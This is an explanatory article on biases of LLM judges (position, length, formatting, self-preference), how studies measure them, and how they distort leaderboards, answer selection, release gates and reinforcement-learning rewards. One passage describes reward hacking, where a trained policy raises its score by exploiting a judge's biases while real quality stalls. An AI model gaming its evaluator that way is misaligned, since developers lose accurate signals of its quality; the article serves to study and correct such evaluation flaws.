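# What happens when biased LLM judges rank, select and train language models

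## What an LLM judge is and where its verdicts are used

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models, choose the best of several answers, train new models and decide whether a new version is fit for release. A judge costs far less than a human reader and can grade work that has no answer key. But judges tend to favour certain wordings, lengths and layouts regardless of the answer's quality, and this can bias any decision based on their verdicts.

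*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "Give an accurate and informative overview of the Moon" in a test of fifteen judges. One model might answer in three plain sentences: the Moon orbits the Earth, it has almost no atmosphere, and its surface gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. Another might put the same three facts under bold headings and add a phrase such as "a point of fundamental importance in planetary science" to each. The second answer is much longer but gives no more information about the Moon. Xu and colleagues showed the judges pairs of answers roughly like these, labelled A and B. They asked "Which answer is more accurate and complete?" and told the judges to reply with a single letter, "A" or "B".

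Neither letter is right for the Moon pair. Over many such pairs, a judge that responds only to content should pick the long answer about half the time. A judge that picks the long answer much more often has a judge bias, meaning a systematic preference for a feature that does not make an answer better for its purpose. The definition includes "for its purpose" because length sometimes does make an answer better. Xu and colleagues found that in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores.

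### How a judge gives its verdict

The Moon question is an example of pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers and names the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer prompt of the same type. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then output a code for A, B or a tie. It must not let the order or length of the answers influence its verdict. These instructions conflict slightly, because a judge that must reward detail and ignore length has to decide which extra words count as detail.

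In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each answer a score on its own. Zheng and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two judges score each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, in steps of a quarter point, and took the mean. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per answer, so the work grows more slowly than when comparing every pair of models, where ten models make 45 pairs per question and fifty make 1,225. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

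Human graders have the same trouble with absolute scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site asks for comparisons because it is hard to set a consistent grading standard across so many people.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, has fifteen criteria per task. The judge checks the answer against one criterion per call and returns pass or fail, so it cannot offset a failure on one criterion with a success on another. A formula then combines the fifteen results. *SIGMA* (2026) takes the plain average of the yes-or-no verdicts, so an answer that meets six of eight criteria scores 0.75.

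Rubrics can also be used to compare pairs of responses. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge is prompted to mark both candidates pass or fail on every criterion and then pick an overall winner, disregarding length, formatting polish and writing style unless a criterion requires them. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but layout can still sway its verdict on a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly".

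### From verdicts to scores

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins. A model that wins 64 of 100 has a win rate of 64%. That figure depends on the opponents: 64% against weak models is a lesser achievement than 64% against strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, allows for this by giving every model a single strength score, written θ (theta), such that

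P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If model A has a score of 1.2 and model B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The formula therefore predicts that A will win about 69 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

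An analyst looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every model's θ doesn't change any prediction, and the analyst can choose where to center the scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, sets the average rating at 1000.

The formula also assumes that one score per model is enough to predict the odds for every pair. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) compares those odds with 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between closely related models, such as two versions of one model, were more lopsided than the scores implied, but correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Readers can therefore trust the order of such a leaderboard more than its predicted odds for closely related models.

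### Why developers use judges, and for what

The most obvious reason to use an LLM judge is cost. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to have two judges score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 200 comparisons by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, would cost 1.4 cents at July 2026 list prices. Judges are also fast and cheap enough to grade new answers during a training run. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for a small run of 50 training steps.

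Many tasks also have no answer key. A program can check the total of a shopping bill, but not a travel post about Hawaii, which one of Zheng and colleagues' prompts asks for. They found that older automatic measures, which score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, were ineffective for open questions of this kind.

Ranking models is the most visible use. A benchmark's operator sends the same prompts to many models, collects a judge's verdicts and turns them into win rates or strength scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example, GDPval-AA, where models complete 220 tasks by producing files such as documents and spreadsheets. A panel of judges compares the results in pairs, and the operator converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess rating scale based on the same idea as Bradley-Terry scores. Buyers and developers read the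 resulting table as a ranking of quality. Chatbot Arena publishes a similar table based on people's votes.

A judge can also pick among answers to a single prompt. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers, has a judge score them, and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the only one the user sees. The same procedure can filter a large pool of machine-written text before anyone trains on it. Pointwise scoring needs n judge calls, while comparing every pair in both orders needs n(n − 1), or 870 for the pools of 30 answers that Xu and colleagues built. Only the top of the ranking matters here, so a judge can misorder most of the weaker answers without doing harm, but one mistake about the best answer can spoil the result.

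The third use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces an output, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a separate model that developers train on preference data to score the policy's outputs. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) learned from human choices between pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, and in 2023 the AlpacaFarm project replaced human feedback with an LLM judge's verdicts.

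Developers can also skip the reward model and use a judge's score directly as the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In *SIGMA*, the same model serves as policy and judge, and it judges the final response without access to the reasoning that led to it. Because training adjusts the policy thousands of times toward whatever earns a high score, it can exploit a bias in the judge. The result is called reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises through features that the judge favours while real quality stalls or falls.

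Finally, a judge can gate a release. Before replacing a model already in service, a developer can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts, have a judge compare the answers, and release the new version only if its win rate passes a threshold, say 52%. The two versions are usually very similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* suggests that such comparisons behave oddly because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the verdict depends on the few details in which they differ. If the new version uses more bullet points, for example, a judge that favors them may decide the release on that basis.

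Projects often combine these uses. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three policies on rubric rewards, then measured the improvement partly on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

### The original case for LLM judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues were the first to systematically defend using LLMs as judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. They compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, most of them graduate students. Where neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%.

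That comparison did much to justify replacing human graders, but the 85% leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. With those cases counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. GPT-4 therefore still did as well as a second person. Its agreement with humans was close to 100% when one model was clearly better, but fell to about 70% when the two were evenly matched, as they usually are at a release gate.

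The same paper already listed the main weaknesses. One is position bias, in which a judge prefers an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-4 was shown two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders. It chose the first answer each time and gave greater detail as its reason. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what produced its verdict.

Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer (or sometimes shorter) answers of equal quality. They took an answer about molecular biology that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version, but GPT-4 preferred the original.

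They also suspected that judges favour their own answers, but concluded that they had too little data to settle it. This is now called self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own or its model family's outputs higher than other judges do. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and two outside judges scored the answers almost the same. Claude would show self-preference if, as judge, it chose its own answer in such pairs more often than outside judges did.

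The last bias usually listed is style bias, a preference for certain formatting, tone or wording when the content is the same. For example, a judge with this bias might pick the Moon answer with bold headings over the same sentences in plain text. The strength of each of these biases varies among current judges and has to be measured.

Zheng and colleagues reported one further failing, a lack of skill rather than a preference. When asked separately, GPT-4 could work out that a basket of books cost $280. When judging two wrong answers to the same problem, it endorsed the one that gave $295 and repeated the faulty sum.

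### Noise and bias

A judge's verdict can be wrong in two ways, and they call for different remedies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum of three terms:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise is random error. The same judge may choose A on one call and B on the next, and its errors go in both directions. If a judge chose between the two Moon answers by coin toss, the long answer's win rate would usually be between 40% and 60% over 100 comparisons. Over 10,000, it would usually be between 49% and 51%, close to the correct value of 50%.

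Suppose the judge prefers the long answer 60% of the time (an invented figure). More comparisons bring the measured win rate closer to 60% and shrink the margin of error, which makes the wrong result look more certain. The same thing happens to a ranking. Suppose a terse model is better than a wordy one by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the judge's preference for elaboration adds 0.5 to the wordy model's score. The fitted scores will put the wordy model ahead by 0.2. Xu and colleagues proved that when a judge rewards presentation, simple win-counting converges to quality plus the presentation bonus, and more comparisons don't remove the bonus.

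Position bias is a partial exception because the person running the comparison controls the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues proposed two ways to deal with it. One is to assign positions at random, so that each model gets the advantage equally often and the effect cancels over a large sample. The other is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Swapping the answers does not remove preferences for length or style, because each model's answer keeps its length and style in either position.

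Verdicts on ordinary answers, no matter how many, cannot show how much of a model's success comes from quality and how much from presentation, because each answer comes in only one form. Xu and colleagues describe two ways to find out. An evaluator can have the judge compare a plain and an elaborate version of the same content, as in the Moon pair, where a consistent preference for one version can only come from the presentation. Or the evaluator can check a sample of the verdicts against a reference judgment, which is a human label, an answer key or a stronger judge's verdict. Human labels are imperfect too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that people apply instructions inconsistently, and that a judge fine-tuned on their ratings picks up their biases.

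## How to measure a judge's biases

A test for judge bias uses a pair of answers for which the evaluator already knows how an unbiased judge would behave. If the evaluator swaps the order of the two answers, the same one should win. If the answers have the same content, each should win about half the time. Neither test needs human labels, so it makes sense to run them first and compare the judge with human verdicts last. Three studies from 2026 ran such tests on 5, 21 and 15 judges. Their results differ sharply, even for the same models, largely because they used different pairs and defined the biases differently.

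### Swapping the order of two answers

The evaluator has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, then calculates two figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from one half. Each answer appears once in each position, so a consistent lean towards the first or second must come from the order.

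Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both figures in a study of 21 judges from nine providers, which produced about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On answers from MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125.

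The flip rate helps separate bias from noise. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, so its reversals must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. Qwen had a similar flip rate, 19%, but heavily favoured one position.

Qwen's two figures are not quite consistent. If ties are rare, a judge that reverses on 19% of pairs can give one position at most about 59.5% of the wins, which is a bias of 0.095 by the stated definition. The published values may instead be the gap between the two positions' shares, which is twice the bias as defined. That would not change which judges are most biased, but it would affect comparisons with other studies.

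Flip rates also depend on the answers being compared. The median judge reversed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, flipped on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 4% and 2%. A developer should therefore run the swap test on the kind of answers the judge will grade.

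Repeating a comparison in the same order tests the judge's stability. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and computed a reliability score, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Qwen had both the highest score in the study, 0.992, and the largest position bias. High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

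### Matched pairs for length, formatting and tone

To test for length or style bias, the evaluator needs matched pairs like the two Moon answers. Soumik (2026) built such pairs in a paper that shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with the work of Liu and colleagues but is otherwise unrelated. He wrote up results for five judges on 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. For every question he had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce

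- a short answer and a longer one that elaborated on it without new facts (64 and 178 words on average),
- the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type,
- two identical answers, as a check on position bias.

The judges could answer A, B or tie, and "tie" was always the right verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the version the judge is suspected of favoring minus the share for the other version. A judge that picks markdown in 80 pairs of 100, prose in 10 and a tie in 10 would score +0.70.

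Formatting had by far the most consistent effect. The style scores, where positive values mean a preference for markdown over prose, were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik ran each style pair in both orders and averaged the results, so position cannot explain the scores. The preference varied with the subject. Claude chose markdown in all 20 mathematics comparisons but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45).

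The judges differed even in the direction of their length bias. Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12). Claude chose the short version only six more times than the long one in 50 pairs, which is too small a difference to establish a preference for shorter answers. Length bias also depended on the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step first, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. A bias score therefore applies only to a particular combination of judge and prompt, and a developer who rewrites the prompt has to measure again.

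Matched pairs need checking before use. In 16 of the 50 length pairs Soumik used, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. His first analysis scored verdicts by the position of the supposedly longer answer, which inflated the values, so he had to rescore the verdicts by actual length.

Xu and colleagues allowed no ties. They assembled each answer from true and false statements, measured its quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and added elaborating clauses like those in the Moon example independently of quality. In a preliminary check with pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated answer and always chose the markdown answer. When the extra text was obvious filler, however, it marked the longer answer down. Such a judge favors apparent substance, so an evaluator who pads answers with empty sentences may wrongly conclude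 that it has no length bias.

Xu and colleagues used the full set of verdicts to estimate how much elaboration added to an answer's strength on the Bradley-Terry scale for each of fifteen judges. Five inexpensive judges gave it a large bonus, from 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B. Taken at face value, 1.78 means that the more elaborate of two equally good answers wins about 86% of the time. Most of the stronger judges had estimates between 0.05 and 0.63, and Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred terse answers (−0.50). The estimates depend partly on a statistical assumption about how quality and elaboration are related, so they are more useful for comparing judges than for measuring the absolute size of each judge's bias.

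Tone has been studied less. Xu and colleagues tested clauses that made answers both longer and more authoritative, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. Soumik compared only markdown and prose, and says he did not measure the effect of formal versus casual wording. To test for tone bias, an evaluator would have to write the same facts in, say, a confident and a hesitant voice, keep the length equal, and check that the rewrite had not changed any claim.

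### Cutting an answer short

A judge that chose at random would get a perfect score of zero on every matched pair, so the evaluator also needs pairs in which one answer is worse. To make such pairs, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The judge should prefer the complete answer.

Claude and both Gemini models did so in 100% of pairs, GPT-4o in 96% and Llama in 88%. None of the five judges was indifferent to missing content, so the near-zero scores for Claude and GPT-4o on the length pairs probably reflect some ability to tell padding from information.

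Passing the truncation test does not show that a judge is free of length bias, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also pass. The results need to be read alongside those from the matched pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recognised every truncated answer but still preferred padded answers by a wide margin. The test is also easy, because the truncated answers have lost more than half their text. Removing a single necessary sentence, such as a warning about a drug interaction, would be a harder test and closer to the mistakes that matter in practice.

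### Agreement corrected for chance

The last test compares the judge's decisions with reference labels, usually from humans. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases where the two agree, but a judge can score well without any skill. Suppose human reviewers pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time and never catches a bad answer.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

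κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The humans pass 90% of answers and the lenient judge passes 100%, so they would agree on 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% by chance. Their actual agreement is also 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A second judge fails 10 of the 100 answers, five of them correctly. It agrees with the humans on 85 passes and 5 fails, which is again 90%, but unlike the lenient judge it finds some of the bad answers. Its chance agreement with the humans is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

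The calculation works the same way with ties. Soumik compared his judges with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The humans chose A in 158 pairs, B in 145 and a tie in 97. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose A in 161, B in 141 and a tie in 98, and it matched the human label 58% of the time. Multiplying the human and Claude shares for each verdict and adding the three products gives a chance agreement of 0.346, so κ = (0.580 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.36. Claude often disagreed with the humans on individual pairs, even though its overall mix of verdicts was almost identical to theirs.

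Norman and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two measures on MT-Bench, where raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance alone cannot produce this gap, although they attribute it to chance. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, and with three it gives 0.78. The more likely cause is that their raw agreement leaves out pairs that the humans called ties, while kappa seems to count them. On RewardBench, which has no ties because every pair has one preferred answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what the formula predicts. Comparing two agreement figures therefore requires knowing how ties were handled in each.

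Kappa also depends on what the reference labels record. On MT-Bench, where they record human preferences, the 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where they record correctness, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts people's preferences fairly well may still be poor at spotting a wrong answer.

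A judge can have a high kappa and still be biased. Kappa counts disagreements without regard to their direction, so ten random errors lower it about as much as ten errors that all favour the longer answer.

### Why the studies disagree

All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, at least by name, so we can compare them directly. The style and length scores below come from Soumik's matched pairs, and the other two columns from Norman and colleagues' ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

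| Judge | Style bias, matched pairs | Length bias, matched pairs | Length correlation, ordinary pairs | Position bias, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 | 0.125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 | 0.045 |

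Soumik reported a position bias of at most 0.04 for every judge and called it negligible. Norman and colleagues found a bias at least three times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik probably found less bias because he used identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to notice that the two texts were the same. Judges can't do that with real pairs, whose answers differ. His own MT-Bench results also suggest this. When he asked GPT-4o to judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted any disagreement as a tie, its ties rose from 4% to 21%. The order evidently changed many verdicts, even though GPT-4o had shown almost no preference between identical texts.

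Xu and colleagues found much stronger position effects, including in expensive judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the first answer a bonus of 1.42 on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to win about 81% of comparisons between equally good answers. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of just 0.015 for the same model. These results can both be right, because a bonus of 1.42 matters little when one answer is clearly better: an answer 4 points better on the same scale would still win about 93% of the time when shown second. MT-Bench contains many pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and its judges could call ties, whereas Xu and colleagues forced a choice on every pair. Position bias measured on a mixed set of answers therefore understates the bias between answers of similar quality.

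The results on length are harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues defined length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means length does not predict the winner. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.011. They recommended that evaluators stop treating length as a leading concern for standard pairwise prompts, but cautioned that they had tried only one prompt and one definition. Yet Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correlations were near zero, strongly preferred the longer answer in Soumik's pairs.

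One reason is that a correlation over ordinary answers mixes length with quality. If the longer answers are slightly worse on average, a judge's preferences for length and for quality can cancel out. But they are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in all 21 judges, and the paper does not explain why they might. Until someone rechecks the raw verdicts, the near-zero correlations are a weak reason to skip the matched-pair test, which holds content constant.

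### Whether stronger judges have solved the problem

The case for stronger judges rests mainly on Xu and colleagues' results. They describe length bias as strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones (the most capable models available). By "absent" they mean that most frontier judges still identified the five best answers in a pool of 30 without any correction, not that the judges had no bias. Several did give elaboration a modest bonus, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.46) and DeepSeek V4-flash (0.63). The best answers in each pool contained no false statements and were a full point ahead of the rest, so a bonus of that size was too small to lift a worse answer above them. The sample is also small, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one pool and the other frontier judges two or three.

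Price is an imperfect guide to a judge's bias. Phi-4, a small open model, gave elaboration a bonus of only 0.34. The weakest of the fifteen judges preferred terse answers, but it could hardly tell good answers from bad, so its lack of bias toward length is not a reason to use it.

More capable judges don't always show less position bias. In Norman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed few verdicts on either benchmark when the order of the answers was swapped. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a position bias of 0.083, higher than GPT-4.1 (0.053) and GPT-4o (0.045). Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three judges built to reason at length would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They switched off or restricted the models' reasoning to keep the comparison even, so a judge that reasons fully before answering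 might do better or worse.

Soumik found the largest effects for formatting, but there is no comparable evidence on newer models. He ran his judges between April and June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable in his set, had the strongest preference for markdown. Neither of the other two studies measured formatting bias across its judges. Stronger judges do seem less easily swayed by elaboration, and some have little position bias, but a developer cannot assume that either is true of a particular model without testing it.

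### When people like long, formatted answers too

One objection to all these tests is that human readers may also prefer headings, bullet points and fuller explanations, in which case a judge with the same preferences would be rating answers correctly. Soumik's results by subject give this some support. The preference for markdown was weakest in creative writing, and a list of steps plausibly helps a reader more in a mathematical solution than in a story.

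Whether a judge's preference for markdown is a bias depends on what the verdict is for. If a company wants to know which answer its customers would choose, the right reference is what customers choose, and a judge that picks markdown as often as they do is not biased. If the question is which answer is correct, two versions with the same content are equally good, and any consistent preference between them is a bias. If the question is which answer is more readable, part of the preference may be justified, because formatting can make the same facts easier to use.

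Most of Soumik's judges favored markdown more than the two human readers he compared them with. He and a volunteer each read 30 of the style pairs, with the formatting displayed, and chose the version they would rather read and use. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. The human figure comes from only 60 choices, half of them Soumik's own, and sampling error alone could move it by about 13 points either way. The two readers agreed on just 53% of pairs. People seem to be divided over formatting, so a judge that picks markdown nearly every time misrepresents their preferences even if a slight majority favors it.

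*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied length using a larger set of human choices, 12,249 comparisons from SciArena in which 102 researchers chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. It estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed with each of its features, holding the others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the length gap lowered the chance of winning with the researchers by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Two of the four LLM judges that saw the same pairs, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork-Critic, a model trained to compare answers, showed almost no preference for length.

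All four judges had a stronger preference than the researchers for answers that drew on a wider range of sources (5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8). The researchers could open the cited papers, while the judges saw only the names and dates in the text. These are associations in existing data, so some unmeasured quality of the answers may partly explain them. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias to the judge's prompt, at least 97% of verdicts stayed the same.

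In some collections people do favour longer text, as with the SummEval summaries mentioned earlier, so a judge's length bias should be measured as the gap between its preference for longer text and the reference's preference on the same pairs. Xu and colleagues show this with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that includes some deliberately attractive wrong answers. On the set's natural pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 55% of the time and humans had labelled it better 56% of the time, so the judge showed no sign of excess preference for length. In one misleading subset, the judge chose the longer answer only 40% of the time, but that was still 27 percentage points more often than the human labels, which marked it as better in just 13% of pairs.

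The reference labels used to check a judge can share its bias. In Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, longer answers tend to rank higher, partly because GPT-4 rewards detail. A judge that favors long answers would look accurate when checked against those rankings. Human labels avoid that particular problem but require enough raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five sets of human ratings for toxicity, safety and offensiveness. Most benchmarks use at most five raters per item, and the researchers found that capturing the spread of opinion reliably often takes more than ten. If the aim is only to check whether a judge matches the majority, the same budget is better spent on more items with a few raters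 each. Measuring how strongly people prefer bullet points requires many raters per pair of answers, because it depends on the spread of opinion.

### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises advice on auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. First, teams should have the judge score the same output several times, because large variation in the scores suggests that the rubric is ambiguous. Second, they should compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa, because a lenient judge looks accurate on a test set where most answers are good. Third, they should use several judges. They can give each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy, or run at least two different models on the same output and look for disagreement.

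The advice to compare judges with humans is sound, but repeated scoring and looking for disagreement between models can both miss the biases that the guidance warns about. Qwen 3 8B, the most position-biased of the 21 judges, would have passed the repeated-scoring check. Disagreement between models reveals a bias only if the models do not share it. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, so a panel drawn from those four would mostly have agreed.

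Norman and colleagues propose a checklist that closes one of these gaps. They recommend kappa, at least three repeat runs, two benchmarks of different kinds and a swap test, and they warn against trusting a highly repeatable judge until its position bias is shown to be below 0.10. The checklist has no test for length or formatting. A developer who follows either set of advice would still need to add matched pairs. Fifty questions were enough for Soumik to detect a preference as large as the one for markdown.

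## How bias changes a leaderboard

A biased judge ranks the worse of two models higher whenever its bias towards that model is larger than the real difference in quality between them. The top models on a leaderboard are often close in quality, so a modest bias can decide which one comes first.

Suppose model A is slightly worse than model B, by 0.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased judge would prefer A in σ(−0.10), or 47.5%, of their comparisons. If A writes longer answers and the judge's bias toward length adds 0.163 to A's apparent strength, A appears better than B by 0.063. It then wins σ(0.063), or 51.6%, of the comparisons, and the leaderboard ranks the worse model first. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, the real gap is about 17 points and the length bonus is about 28.

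More verdicts don't remove a bias, as the first section explained, and here they make the wrong order look certain. The standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons is √(p(1 − p) / n), so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth:

| Comparisons | Expected win rate of A | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that A finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51.6% | 2.2 points | 47.2% to 56.0% | about 76% |
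| 50,000 | 51.6% | 0.22 points | 51.1% to 52.0% | almost 100% |

With 500 comparisons, the interval still includes the correct 47.5%, and B comes out ahead by chance in about one run out of four. With 50,000, the whole interval lies above 50%, and A's lead would be significant under any standard test, although B is the better model.

Whether a bias changes the ranking depends on both its size and how much the models differ in the trait the judge favors. A bias that helps every model equally doesn't change the order. In the example, the bonus of 0.163 is the effect of a length difference of one standard deviation. If A's answers were longer by only half a standard deviation, the bonus would be about 0.08 and B would stay ahead. A stronger bias can overcome larger gaps in quality. GPT-4o-mini's bonus for elaboration, 0.98 in the previous section, could lift an elaborate model above a terse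 one that deserves to win almost 73% of their comparisons.

### Refitting MT-Bench

The figure of 0.163 comes from Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. They took existing GPT-4 verdicts on MT-Bench and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for the judge's biases. In simplified form:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ + βL + λA − λB).

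Here γ is the bonus for being shown first, L is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and β is the effect of length. The λ terms are the judge's affinity for each model, meant to capture a preference for models from its own provider. The fit also used pointwise scores and adjusted for each question's difficulty and each judge's severity.

The length effect was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The same-family effect was 0.411, enough to turn an even match into a 60% win rate. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.80 means that about 10% of pairs changed order, which would be 19 of the 190 pairs in a table of 20 models.

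The length estimate is the most reliable of these results, although Katoch and colleagues overstate it by calling it independent of content. The fit controls for each model's average ability, but a model may write longer answers to the questions where it has more to contribute. Some of the 0.163 could therefore reflect better answers rather than a bias toward length, a problem that matched pairs avoid.

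The position effect is less certain. The estimate is −0.165, a lean towards the second answer, but the interval as printed runs from −0.253 to +0.076. That includes zero, so the result doesn't establish any position bias. A minus sign may be missing from the upper end, because −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval, as it is for length.

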